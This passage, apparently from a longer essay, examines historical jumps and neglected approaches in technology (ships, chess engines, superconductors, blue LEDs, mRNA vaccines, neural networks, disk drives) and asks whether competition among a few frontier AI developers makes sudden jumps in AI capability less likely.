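The *Great Eastern* is almost the opposite case, a jump in ship size that wasn't worth having. The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it for voyages to the Far East, and it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. There was never enough demand for those voyages. The owners ran it across the Atlantic instead, but they never filled its holds, and they sold it after losing money for years. It then laid telegraph cables, including the successful Atlantic cable of 1866.

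The *Great Eastern*, at 18,915 gross tons, remained exceptionally large for decades. Among the liners in The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size*, the *City of Paris* of 1889 and the *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* of 1897 were both smaller, and the first to exceed it was the *Mauretania* of 1907. Other shipbuilders had apparently been right not to build anything so large. Competition removes opportunities for profit, but it doesn't stop somebody with enough money from making an unprofitable leap. An AI developer could similarly cause a jump by training a model far larger than revenue from customers would justify.

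The size of the leap depends heavily on the measure. The figure of 400 years comes from comparing the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's battleships, because no long record exists for ships in general. Sempere's separate check, *Discontinuous Progress*, puts the ship only about 40 years ahead by length. The choice of curve matters even more. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* finds eleven jumps of between 10 and 100 years in the tonnage of the navy's largest ships. This is a problem for the competition argument, because rival navies cared a great deal about their battleships. All eleven jumps disappear if the trend is a hyperbola, a curve that keeps getting steeper, and the *Great Eastern* is then only 11 to 13 years ahead. But that hyperbola reaches infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, so it is hard to take seriously as a forecast.

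### Computer chess

Chess programs improved very smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the best ratings from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump of ten years or more. The most noticeable departure from the trend is a four-year jump in the Swedish ratings in 2008, when the association moved some programs to faster computers just as a new version of a program called Rybka took the lead. The faster computers seem to have added about 120 points. Rating lists that kept their old hardware also rose sharply, so Rybka accounted for part of the jump.

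Chess suits the competition argument because a rating measures exactly what programmers were trying to improve. The survey's other AI trend, accuracy in an image-labeling contest, is similar. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend, though the trend was just two years old. Two trends are a very small sample, and the survey doesn't include Go, where performance jumped with AlphaGo and its successors after a long period of low investment.

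Chess programs improved smoothly, but programmers didn't find the available gains early. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a much later program, could have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997. The post puts the gap at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. Programmers competing directly with one another thus went years without this improvement in efficiency, then obtained it in many small pieces.

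Some of those pieces were probably out of reach in 1994, because programmers test changes by having programs play thousands of games, which takes a lot of computing power. Others may have been easy gains that everybody missed. The ratings would look much the same either way, as long as nobody found several of the large gains at once.

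## Neglected approaches that later paid off

A large jump can happen even if nobody missed a chance to make it sooner. A neglected approach that finally succeeds may have been untried, meaning that people already had everything they needed but nobody did the work. Or it may have been blocked, meaning that a few people were working on it but couldn't succeed until something else arrived, such as a better material or a faster computer. Only an untried approach is an easy gain that competitors missed. More competition might also have removed a block sooner, but somebody would first have had to fund that work.

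### Ceramic superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Researchers discovered the first one in 1911. By 1973 they had raised the record temperature to 23.3 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), where it stayed for 13 years. Nearly all researchers were searching among metal alloys.

Many physicists thought there was little left to find in superconductivity. Forgan (2011) recalls in *Resistance is futile* that the theorist Bill McMillan argued in 1968 that the temperature at which materials superconduct had a natural upper limit, and that the record was probably close to it. In the accepted theory, superconductivity depends on an interaction between electrons and the surrounding crystal. If the interaction is too strong, the crystal may change its structure instead of superconducting. Many people left the field soon afterwards.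 In *Understanding Superconductivity*, McKelvey remembers asking Bernd Matthias, who had discovered several of the best superconductors, when the record might reach 77 K. Matthias thought even 40 K was unlikely in their lifetimes. His rules of thumb for finding new superconductors included staying away from oxides.

A few oxides did superconduct, and two discovered in the 1970s reached 13 K. Researchers in the United States and Japan tried to improve one of them but failed. In 1983, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's Zurich laboratory started looking at other oxides, which they knew well, though they knew little about raising the temperature at which materials superconduct. The University of Zurich describes their work as a confidential "submarine project". Bednorz and Müller (1987) recall in *Perovskite-Type Oxides* that they borrowed another group's equipment and measured their samples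 late in the evening. They spent two years on nickel compounds without success.

In late 1985 Bednorz read a French paper about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. He made some samples in a day. When he measured them in January 1986, the resistance of one dropped by half at 11 K. Within two weeks he and Müller had found samples in which the drop began at 35 K.

Other people had already made similar materials. The French chemists wanted catalysts, so the paper that Bednorz read covered temperatures only down to −100 °C (173 K). Bednorz and Müller tried to copy the French compound but accidentally made a mixture, and a different compound in it superconducted. Cooling the French samples further might therefore not have led to the discovery, although people sometimes conclude that it would have. A group of Moscow chemists came closer. According to Golovashkin (1987), in *High-temperature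 superconducting ceramics (review of experimental results)*, they had made copper oxides with the right crystal structure in 1979 and shown that these conducted like metals. He thought the discovery could have happened ten years earlier and blamed a "psychological barrier" for the delay.

This approach was therefore untried, and it required no new instrument and very little money. Magnesium diboride is an even clearer example. Chemical suppliers had sold it for many years before anybody found, in 2001, that it superconducts at 39 K, which would have been a record by a wide margin before 1986.

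Good results were also hard to recognize. So many earlier claims of high-temperature superconductivity had failed that people had good reason to doubt the next one. Golovashkin mentions that shortly before the Zurich paper appeared, Japanese physicists reported superconductivity at up to 44.5 K in films containing oxygen. Their report attracted notice but little enthusiasm, partly because nobody could explain how so much aluminum had got into the films. According to *April 1986* (Garisto, 2023), the Zurich paper received no citations in 1986 and more than 1,000 in 1987.

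Confirmation by a Tokyo group in late November 1986 changed people's minds. On January 29, 1987, a team at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, working with Paul Chu's group in Houston, made a related oxide that superconducted at about 92 K. Cheap liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, was now cold enough to make a material superconduct. APS's *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System* calls this modest collaboration a long shot in a field dominated by IBM, Bell Labs and Argonne National Laboratory.

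In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the Zurich material is a jump equal to only 26 years of progress at the previous rate. Its successor caused the survey's 140-year jump by adding 58 K to a record that had been rising by about 0.41 K a year. This larger jump came about two months after the Tokyo confirmation, when several groups were racing to improve on the result. Competition thus worked quickly once the opportunity was visible, but it didn't make the step small. One reason is that each compound has its own critical temperature, so nobody could release half of the improvement.

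The jump in usefulness was much smaller. The ceramics are brittle, and current passes poorly from one crystal to the next. Garisto writes that they remain mostly of interest to scientists, though Forgan lists some practical uses, including filters for mobile-phone base stations.

### Blue light-emitting diodes

By the 1980s manufacturers could make good red light-emitting diodes (LEDs), but not bright blue ones. A blue LED was obviously valuable because a coating that turns some of its light yellow makes the result look white. Most researchers who wanted one disagreed with a small minority about which material to use.

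Almost everybody working on blue LEDs chose zinc selenide. It grows well on crystals of gallium arsenide because the spacing of their atoms differs by only 0.3%. The alternative, gallium nitride, had to be grown on sapphire, where the mismatch is about 16%, and came out full of defects. Nakamura (2014), in *Background Story of the Invention of Efficient Blue InGaN Light Emitting Diodes*, puts its defect density at about a billion per square centimeter, compared with under a thousand for zinc selenide. Researchers believed that an efficient, long-lasting LED needed fewer than a thousand. At a Japanese physics conference in 1992, about 500 people attended the sessions on zinc selenide and about five attended those on gallium nitride, including Isamu Akasaki (the chairman), Hiroshi Amano (the speaker) and Shuji Nakamura.

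Nakamura chose gallium nitride in 1989 because hardly anybody worked on it. He wanted a doctorate, which in Japan he could get by publishing five papers, and he thought publishing would be easier in an empty field. He had no confidence that he could invent a blue LED. His employer, the small chemical company Nichia, let him buy a $2 million reactor for growing crystals. Eurotechnology's *Nobel Prize in Physics 2014 for the blue GaN LED* reports that Nichia's president eventually gave him many millions, a large fraction of the company's sales at the time. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that people who pursue neglected opportunities often have unusual aims and somebody else's money.

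For most of this time, though, technical problems held gallium nitride back. In 1972 a researcher from RCA, the American electronics company, produced blue-violet light from it, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Physics recognizes research leading to high brightness blue LEDs*. An LED needs one layer with spare electrons and another with "holes" for electrons to fall into. Adding magnesium to gallium nitride should have made the second layer, but RCA's magnesium-doped layers didn't conduct. Akasaki and Amano first grew much better crystals by putting a thin layer of aluminum nitride on the sapphire, then found in 1989 that an electron beam could make the magnesium-doped layer conduct. Nakamura, who had spent a year and a half rebuilding his crystal-growing reactor, explained in 1992 that hydrogen from the growing process had been disabling the magnesium, and that heating the crystal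 above about 400 °C without hydrogen drove it out.

That last solution was simple for a problem that had lasted 20 years. With more researchers, somebody might well have tried it sooner. But heating alone wouldn't have produced a bright LED. The best designs also needed a very thin middle layer containing indium, which boils away at the temperatures used to grow gallium nitride. Nakamura and a colleague grew the first good layers containing indium in 1992.

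The brightness of Nakamura's LEDs tripled from 42 microwatts in 1991 to 125 in 1993, then rose twelvefold to 1,500 in 1994. At the earlier pace, the twelvefold increase would have taken about four and a half years, though two measurements are a very poor basis for a trend. The change seemed more sudden to customers, because LEDs for everyday use needed well over 1,000 microwatts. An analyst quoted in *Game-changer* (2014) estimated that the blue LED had created a market worth $17.7 billion.

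According to the slides for Nakamura's lecture on the Nobel Prize website (2018), more than 99% of the researchers trying to make blue LEDs in 1989 worked on zinc selenide, which turned out to be a dead end. Their choice was sensible, because zinc selenide had fewer defects than gallium nitride and they expected fewer defects to mean a better LED. None of them knew that gallium nitride could produce bright light despite its defects. As in the search models, hundreds of researchers who make the same bet provide much less protection against a sudden jump in progress than you would expect from their number.

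### Messenger RNA vaccines

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries instructions from a cell's genes to the machinery that makes proteins. An mRNA vaccine gives cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, so the immune system learns to recognize it. In 1990 a group in Wisconsin showed that injecting mRNA into a mouse's muscle could make the muscle produce a chosen protein.

Few researchers followed this up because mRNA breaks down quickly, does not easily enter cells and can cause dangerous inflammation. DNA and modified viruses looked like better ways to deliver genetic instructions. Katalin Karikó, who worked on mRNA at the University of Pennsylvania, repeatedly failed to win grants, and the university demoted her in 1995. Ten years later she and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of mRNA's four chemical building blocks largely stopped it from triggering an inflammatory immune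 response. That discovery also attracted little attention at first.

An mRNA vaccine also needed a way to get the mRNA into cells. Companies working on a different kind of RNA drug supplied one: tiny fat droplets. Regulators approved the first drug to use such droplets in 2018. Meanwhile, researchers studying earlier coronaviruses had learned how to hold the coronavirus spike protein in the shape that produces the best immune response.

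Public spending on mRNA vaccine research was small before the pandemic. Lalani and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, counted $337 million of American government money between 1985 and the start of the pandemic, or less than $10 million a year, and more than $31 billion afterwards, mostly to buy vaccines. Private investors had become interested well before Covid. It is hard to call the approach neglected by December 2018, when the mRNA company Moderna first sold shares to the public and the market valued it at about $7.5 billion, although it had no product.

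In the main trial of the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine, 8 vaccinated people developed Covid, compared with 162 in an equally large placebo group, a reduction of about 95%. Britain authorized the vaccine in December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

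However, mRNA alone doesn't explain this speed. Britain authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a modified virus instead, only four weeks later. Governments had paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and infections were so common that trials gave results quickly. The sudden increase in effort explains much of the jump in development time. The mRNA technology itself improved gradually for 30 years, and most of its obstacles were real. The German company CureVac left out Karikó and Weissman's change, and its first Covid vaccine was only 48% effective in 2021. (It also used a lower dose and faced newer variants of the virus, so the missing change may not be the whole explanation.)

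### Neural networks before 2012

A neural network consists of many simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. The method fell out of favor twice. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* proved that the simplest networks couldn't learn certain easy distinctions, and AI funding went mainly to programs based on logic and written rules. Interest returned in the 1980s, when researchers popularized backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. By the late 1990s most machine learning specialists preferred other methods, such as support vector machines, which were easier to train and had a better mathematical theory.

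Neural networks were never completely neglected. Banks used Yann LeCun's networks to read checks in the 1990s. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small program for Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others who still thought that larger networks would work. Reviewers were often hard on their papers. As late as 2012, a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group even though it reported record results, and LeCun complained publicly that the reviewers didn't understand the method.

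The neglect ended mostly because of data and computing power. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues, in *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, set a record on a standard test with ordinary backpropagation. They attributed it to larger networks, more training images and graphics cards, which had been designed for video games. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet in the image-labeling contest based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs. AlexNet's five guesses did not include the right label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team.

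Training AlexNet took five or six days on two graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each. Together the cards had a peak speed of about 3 trillion calculations a second. The world's fastest supercomputer first passed 1 trillion in late 1996, so a comparable training run would have taken it at least a couple of weeks, and nobody then had a suitable set of photographs. AlexNet also benefited from newer training techniques. So for most of the time that neural networks were unpopular, this particular gain wasn't available at any reasonable price.

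AlexNet's approach became practical only a few years before AlexNet used it. Programmers could use graphics cards for general calculations fairly easily from 2007, and ImageNet appeared in 2009, so rivals had perhaps three years to achieve the same gain first. By 2012, Microsoft, Google and IBM had already found that neural networks improved speech recognition. Progress was more gradual than AlexNet's reputation suggests, which fits the finding that it was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

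Opinion still mattered, because people who believed in neural networks had kept up the skills to build them. If everybody had abandoned neural networks in 2000, nobody would have been ready to use the data and graphics cards when they arrived, and the eventual jump would probably have been later and larger. People who back other AI paradigms today can fairly cite this history, but it gives them more reason to ask what their approach still needs in order to work than to assume that rivals have overlooked it.

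### Papers that researchers recognized late

These cases are famous because they succeeded. Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, looked for delayed recognition more systematically in the citation histories of about 22 million papers from more than a century. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year it appeared to its citations in its most-cited year. They then measured how far its actual citations fell below the line each year, divided each gap by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), and added up the results.

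Suppose a paper gets no citations until 20 years after publication, when it gets 100. The straight line from 0 to 100 rises by 5 citations a year, so the gaps between the line and the paper's actual citations are 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 95, and the paper scores 950. A paper whose citations rose steadily to 100 over the same 20 years would score 0.

Ke and colleagues scored papers on how delayed their recognition was and found a continuous range, with no natural boundary between normal papers and very late ones. Delayed recognition is therefore common in science, although extreme delays are uncommon. Earlier researchers had treated long-ignored papers as rare exceptions. One example from the study is a 1958 method for making graphite oxide, which became popular around 2007. Another is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned quantum mechanics. Its citations rose sharply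 in the 1990s.

Both papers gained attention when later work made them useful. Chemists wanted graphite oxide because physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004. Physicists returned to the 1935 paper when they began using the effect it described to send and process information. Many of the papers with the longest delays in recognition became important in a different field from their own. This suggests that much delayed recognition comes from ideas that were blocked or had no use yet. It also shows that published information can go unused for decades because the people who need it may not read the journals that contain it.

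### Funding rules and unusual projects

Researchers can also avoid a promising idea because their funders punish failure. A scientist on a three-year grant, like a research director who answers to impatient executives, has good reason to prefer a project that will show results before the grant ends.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two American ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time. Its first review is lenient, and it winds down funding gradually for scientists it drops. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually funds a specific project for a shorter period and is less forgiving of failure. The study covered 73 HHMI scientists and 393 similar scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but depended mainly on NIH grants.

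HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 97% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This increase in both successes and failures suggests that they took larger risks, because if HHMI had merely picked better scientists, they should have had more successes and fewer failures.

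The study wasn't randomized. HHMI may have noticed promise that the researchers couldn't measure, and it also gives its scientists more money and prestige. But a separate experiment found a bias against unusual ideas when reviewers choose what to fund. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau and colleagues had 142 medical researchers each score the same 15 proposals. The reviewers gave lower scores to proposals that combined topics in ways the literature hadn't. The experiment couldn't show whether the low scores were deserved, since nobody knew how well the proposals would have worked.

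### How many neglected ideas are worthless

Nobody seems to have measured what share of neglected ideas remain worthless. Somebody would have to list such ideas before knowing how they turned out, then fund proper tests of them. Citation data can't answer the question, because an uncited paper may be wrong, useless, or valuable but still undiscovered.

The share of approaches that fail is probably very high. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, even though companies thought them worth a great deal of money. After the discovery of ceramic superconductors, physicists reported signs of superconductivity at 240 K and even at room temperature. Forgan recalls many claims of superconductivity at extremely high temperatures that nobody could reproduce, and he suspects loose wires caused some of them.

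A low success rate matters less when tests are cheap. Suppose 1 neglected approach in 200 would be worth $1 billion. If a test costs $100,000, finding one success costs $20 million on average, and a field that doesn't run the tests is missing an easy gain. If a test costs $10 million, finding one costs $2 billion, and competitors are right to stay away. Bednorz needed a day to make the samples that led to his discovery, so neglecting copper oxides was a mistake. An AI method that researchers can judge only by training a very large model is closer to the expensive case.

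## Whether established companies overlook new approaches

Bednorz and Müller worked for IBM, which in 1986 was one of the largest companies in the world. According to a popular theory, it is usually companies like IBM that miss a new technology, and they do so because they are well run. If that is true of AI, the presence of rich developers with large research staffs makes jumps in progress less unlikely than it seems to, since all of them might pass over the same approach.

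The theory comes from Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, whose book *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) drew mainly on the history of hard disk drives. He called the process disruptive innovation. It begins with a product that most customers consider worse than the existing one, such as the smaller disk drives of 1981.

| Typical drive in 1981 | 8-inch | 5.25-inch |
|---|---|---|
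| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Price per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price per drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

Companies that made minicomputers (machines about the size of a filing cabinet) bought 8-inch disk drives. They wanted capacity, speed and a low price per megabyte, and the 5.25-inch drive was worse on all three. But makers of desktop computers needed a small, cheap drive, and in 1980 a new company, Seagate, started selling them one that held 5 MB. The Computer History Museum's *1980: Seagate 5.25-inch HDD becomes PC standard* quotes an industry analyst who thought no other model had changed the industry so much.

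The established companies had sensible reasons to stay out of the market for small drives. Their best customers didn't want the drives, and the new market was tiny. A company with $4 billion of sales that hopes to grow by 20% needs $800 million of new business, so a $20 million market would contribute little.

Small drives then improved faster than customers' needs grew. In the previous generation, the capacity of 8-inch drives had grown by more than 40% a year, while the capacity that buyers of mainframes (the largest computers) wanted grew by about 15%. Suppose a mainframe buyer needed 100 MB in 1980, when a good 8-inch drive held 40 MB. At those rates, 8-inch drives would have been big enough in less than five years. They didn't have to match the 14-inch drives that mainframes used, because those already held more than many customers needed. Christensen found that two-thirds of the companies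 making 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch one, and the others were about two years late. All the 14-inch manufacturers eventually left the industry.

### What the leader stands to lose

Arrow's 1962 essay gave one reason to think that an established company gains less from an invention than a newcomer does. Part of the profit from the new product replaces profit that the company was already earning from the old one. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

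In the earlier example, a product costs $60 to make, and an outside inventor who cut the cost to $50 could collect $400 a day in a competitive industry. A monopolist with the same customers would charge $80, sell 20 units a day instead of 40, and earn $400 a day. With the cheaper process, it would charge $75 and earn $625 a day, so it would gain only $225 a day from the invention.

The replacement effect matters less for big inventions. If the cost falls to $10, the monopolist's profit rises by $1,625 a day, compared with $2,025 for the outside inventor. The monopolist's incentive is therefore 80% of the outsider's, up from 56% for the small invention. This means it is a fairly weak explanation for why established companies would neglect the very large gains that would cause jumps.

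Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist also has more to lose. The monopolist above compares its profits with and without the invention, but somebody else may make the invention if it doesn't. Suppose a newcomer gets the $50 process while the old company is still paying $60. In a standard model where each company chooses how much to produce, the newcomer earns $400 a day and the old company only $100. The old company would therefore pay up to $525 a day to get the invention first, which is more than the newcomer would pay. According to Salant's summary of their thesis in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982), even a monopolist that is inefficient at research has a reason to outspend more efficient rivals.

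This depends on research being predictable. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in Gilbert and Newbery's model even a tiny advantage lets the leader preempt its rival. When nobody knows how long an invention will take, the leader keeps earning $400 a day until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry than a newcomer earning nothing.

Arrow's result also concerns cheaper ways to make an existing product. For a new product that competes with the old one, *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that a monopolist selling both can gain more from it than a separate company would, but only if the new product is better than the old one. Christensen's small drives were worse at first, so by this result a newcomer had more to gain from them.

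Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark argued in *Architectural Innovation* (1990) that companies can also fail because they misunderstand a competitor's new product. They studied the makers of machines that align circuit patterns on silicon wafers. A different company led each generation of machines, although the old leaders usually invested heavily in the new one. Engineers at one leader, Kasper Instruments, examined a new machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Its parts were familiar, but Canon had changed how they worked together. A company that has organized its engineers around separate parts may have nobody responsible for noticing such a change. An AI developer could similarly know every technique in a rival's system and still misjudge their combined effect.

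### Tests of the theory

Unusually good records of the disk drive industry let the economist Mitsuru Igami estimate how much each of these motives mattered. His 2013 draft shows that only about half of the established companies ever moved to a new size of drive, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. He estimated how readily customers switched between old and new drives, what the drives cost to make, and what it cost each kind of company to introduce the new size. He then simulated what established companies would have done if they had ignored the sales their new drives would take from their old ones.

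*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) attributes at least 57% of the innovation gap between established disk drive companies and newcomers to the sales that new drives would take from the established companies' older ones. The established companies held back even though they could introduce new drives more cheaply than newcomers and had strong reasons to preempt them. Much of the delay that looks like blindness or bureaucracy may therefore have been deliberate.

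They also knew which sizes were coming, because the industry shared its plans. Igami studied when companies chose to sell a product that everybody expected, so we can learn little from his results about approaches whose value nobody has recognized. A leader's reluctance also slows an industry only if its rivals are reluctant too, and here newcomers were already selling the drives, so buyers didn't have to wait the extra two years.

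The theory holds up less well outside the disk-drive industry. In the *New Yorker* in 2014, the historian Jill Lepore criticized *The Innovator's Dilemma* as "a set of handpicked case studies" (quoted by Downes.ca). She also argued that some of the supposed victims had done well. Seagate was late to the 3.5-inch drive and lost its lead for a time, but it remained one of the world's largest drive makers. Christensen replied that she had judged the theory by his first book and ignored his later revisions to it. He had earlier blamed the lack of statistical support on crude measures, and said that careful study of individual cases would confirm the theory.

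In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh took 77 examples from two of Christensen's books and asked at least one expert on each example whether it contained four elements of his theory.

| Element | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their product | 53 |
| The product had become better than customers needed | 17 |
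| Established companies could have responded but didn't | 47 |
| Established companies floundered as a result | 48 |

Only seven cases had all four elements. If the elements were unrelated, four or five cases would have had all of them by chance, so the elements are only weakly linked, even in examples chosen to illustrate the theory. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later account of the study, acknowledges that the sample wasn't random and says this favored a result that supported the theory.

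Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) describes this as a very literal reading of Christensen. A looser version that ignored the second element would fit more cases, but that element explains why customers eventually accept the newcomer's product. Without it, the theory is mostly a warning that managers sometimes underestimate newcomers. The theory has also made poor predictions. Christensen and a colleague expected 1.8-inch drives to displace the 2.5-inch ones, and told a skeptical executive that he was making the mistake they had described, but the executive turned out to be right.

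King and Baatartogtokh found that at least 30% of the cases could be explained more simply by newcomers outnumbering the established companies. Suppose an established company is five times as likely as any single newcomer to find the best way to use a new technology. If there are 50 newcomers, the established company has only a 1 in 11 chance of finding it. Newcomers can therefore win most of these contests even when the established company has made no mistake.

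### Google, the transformer and ChatGPT

Google helped develop the technology behind ChatGPT. Eight of its researchers invented the transformer, which GPT-3 later used, and published it in June 2017 as a better way to translate text. Google started using a transformer called BERT in its search engine in 2019. In January 2020 it described a chatbot, Meena, with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In 2021 it announced LaMDA, a conversational model with up to 137 billion parameters. PaLM, from April 2022, had 540 billion, about three times as many as GPT-3.

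None of these was a chatbot that anyone could freely use. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who helped build Meena, reportedly pressed for a public release, but executives refused. Shazeer had also co-invented the transformer. Both men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. The model behind it was a modest advance on ones OpenAI was already selling to programmers. OpenAI had trained it further for conversation, using people's ratings of its answers, and put it on a free website. The number of people using language models jumped, although the models' abilities had been improving steadily through GPT-2, GPT-3 and their successors.

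At a staff meeting that December, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, reportedly said that Google had similar technology but would suffer more from mistakes than a startup would, because people rely on its answers. Two incidents supported their concern. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days of complaints about invented facts. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's own chatbot, Bard, contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

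Google also had a search advertising business to protect, which brought in about $162 billion in 2022. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for paid links. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said in 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. This looks like the replacement effect, but executives would be unlikely to say publicly that they were holding back a product to protect advertising, so it is hard to tell how much this motive mattered. Both motives apply mainly to companies with a lot to lose, and OpenAI had much less to lose than Google.

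ChatGPT's challenge to Google fits Christensen's theory only in part. ChatGPT was less reliable than a search engine and had almost no information about events after 2021, and many people used it for tasks that search engines did badly, such as drafting letters and writing code. But Google hadn't ignored the technology, and there is little sign that its search results had become better than people needed.

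Google also adapted. It opened Bard to the public in March 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories the next month. In December it announced Gemini Ultra, reporting a score of 90.0% on a broad test of knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, had scored 86.4%, but Gemini's score was based on 32 attempts at each question. Under the same conditions as GPT-4, Gemini scored 83.7%. In August 2024 an experimental Gemini model took first place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from different models. Google took about a year to come close to OpenAI's best model and about 20 months to pass it on at least one prominent ranking. Its search revenue rose to about $198 billion in 2024.

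Google's caution delayed Google much more than it delayed the field, as the competition argument predicts, because OpenAI sold an early version when Google declined to. However, OpenAI could do this partly because Google had published the transformer. If Google had kept the design secret, rivals would have had to discover it themselves. Judging by Meena, somebody could probably also have offered the public a crude but interesting chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT, so competition was slower here than Christiano's account of eager rivals implies.

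### When a faster-improving approach overtakes

Disruption doesn't have to cause a sudden jump in the performance of the best available product, even when the leader fails completely. Suppose the established product scores 100 and improves by 10% a year, while a newcomer's scores 10 and improves by 50%. The newcomer's product catches up after about seven and a half years, when both score a little over 200. The best score doesn't jump at that point, but it starts growing by 50% a year instead of 10%, so each year brings slightly more than four years of progress at the old rate.

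It does break if the newcomer stays off the market until after the crossing. If the newcomer waits two more years, its first product will be 86% better than the established one, a jump of six and a half years' worth of progress. A newcomer may have reasons to wait. In *Disruptive Timing*, a model of when to enter a market, an entrant can sometimes delay or prevent the established company's response by entering either early or late.

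Readers of the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this using horses and cars. One pointed out that breeders had made horses perhaps a quarter faster since the mid-19th century, and that anyone forecasting the future of transport from that trend would have been badly wrong. Another thought a discontinuity requires only that people find a faster way after a slower one and then switch to it.

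Christiano agreed that new approaches often overtake older ones, but said they usually start out worse. There were many bad cars before there were good ones, so cars replaced horses slowly. The dates support him. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, but the number of horses and mules in the United States didn't peak until the late 1910s, at about 26 million, and there were still about 3 million in 1960. For algorithms, Christiano guessed that big jumps accounted for roughly 10% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, on problems people care about, and that the rest was relatively smooth.

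The second reader replied that a weak beginning makes the later change more abrupt. While cars were worse than horses, they attracted little money, so easy improvements remained for the people who entered the industry once cars became useful. An investor in the horse trade could have known about every bad car and still lost everything. The reader also argued that a few inventions have far more effect than the rest, so the fact that most new approaches never overtake existing ones is little reassurance. People have to understand the technology to know whether a particular approach will overtake the existing ones, because past growth rates don't show this.

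Christiano is more convincing about jumps in the best available product, but the reader's point about money is harder to dismiss for AI than for cars. Car factories, paved roads and filling stations took decades to build, whereas AI developers could move their existing compute to a new approach. Because most of them are pursuing similar approaches, they could all do so within months of seeing it work.

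## Whether a few frontier developers are enough competition

Rivals can take partial gains from one another only if they are fairly close, and they will find an unusual approach early only if one of them is looking for it. Today's frontier developers are close rivals, but they put most of their effort into one paradigm. They train large neural networks on huge datasets, then improve them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

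### How close the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place in turn, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest was 98 days, held by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before it answers).

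These figures count models rather than companies, which makes the lead look less stable than it was. By Epoch's scores and release dates, OpenAI led from September 2024 until June 2026, except for two periods of about three weeks when Google was ahead, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later with Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the other changes were one OpenAI model replacing another. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic took first place in June 2026 for the first time in over a year, when Claude Fable 5 scored 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160. Epoch's analysis of leads still has GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead. Differences this small mean little because the uncertainty range for each score covers more than ten points.

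The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point equals about 26 days of progress. At that rate, the gaps between companies in mid-June 2026 were as follows.

| Developer | Model | Score | Approximate gap to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1 week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
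| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |
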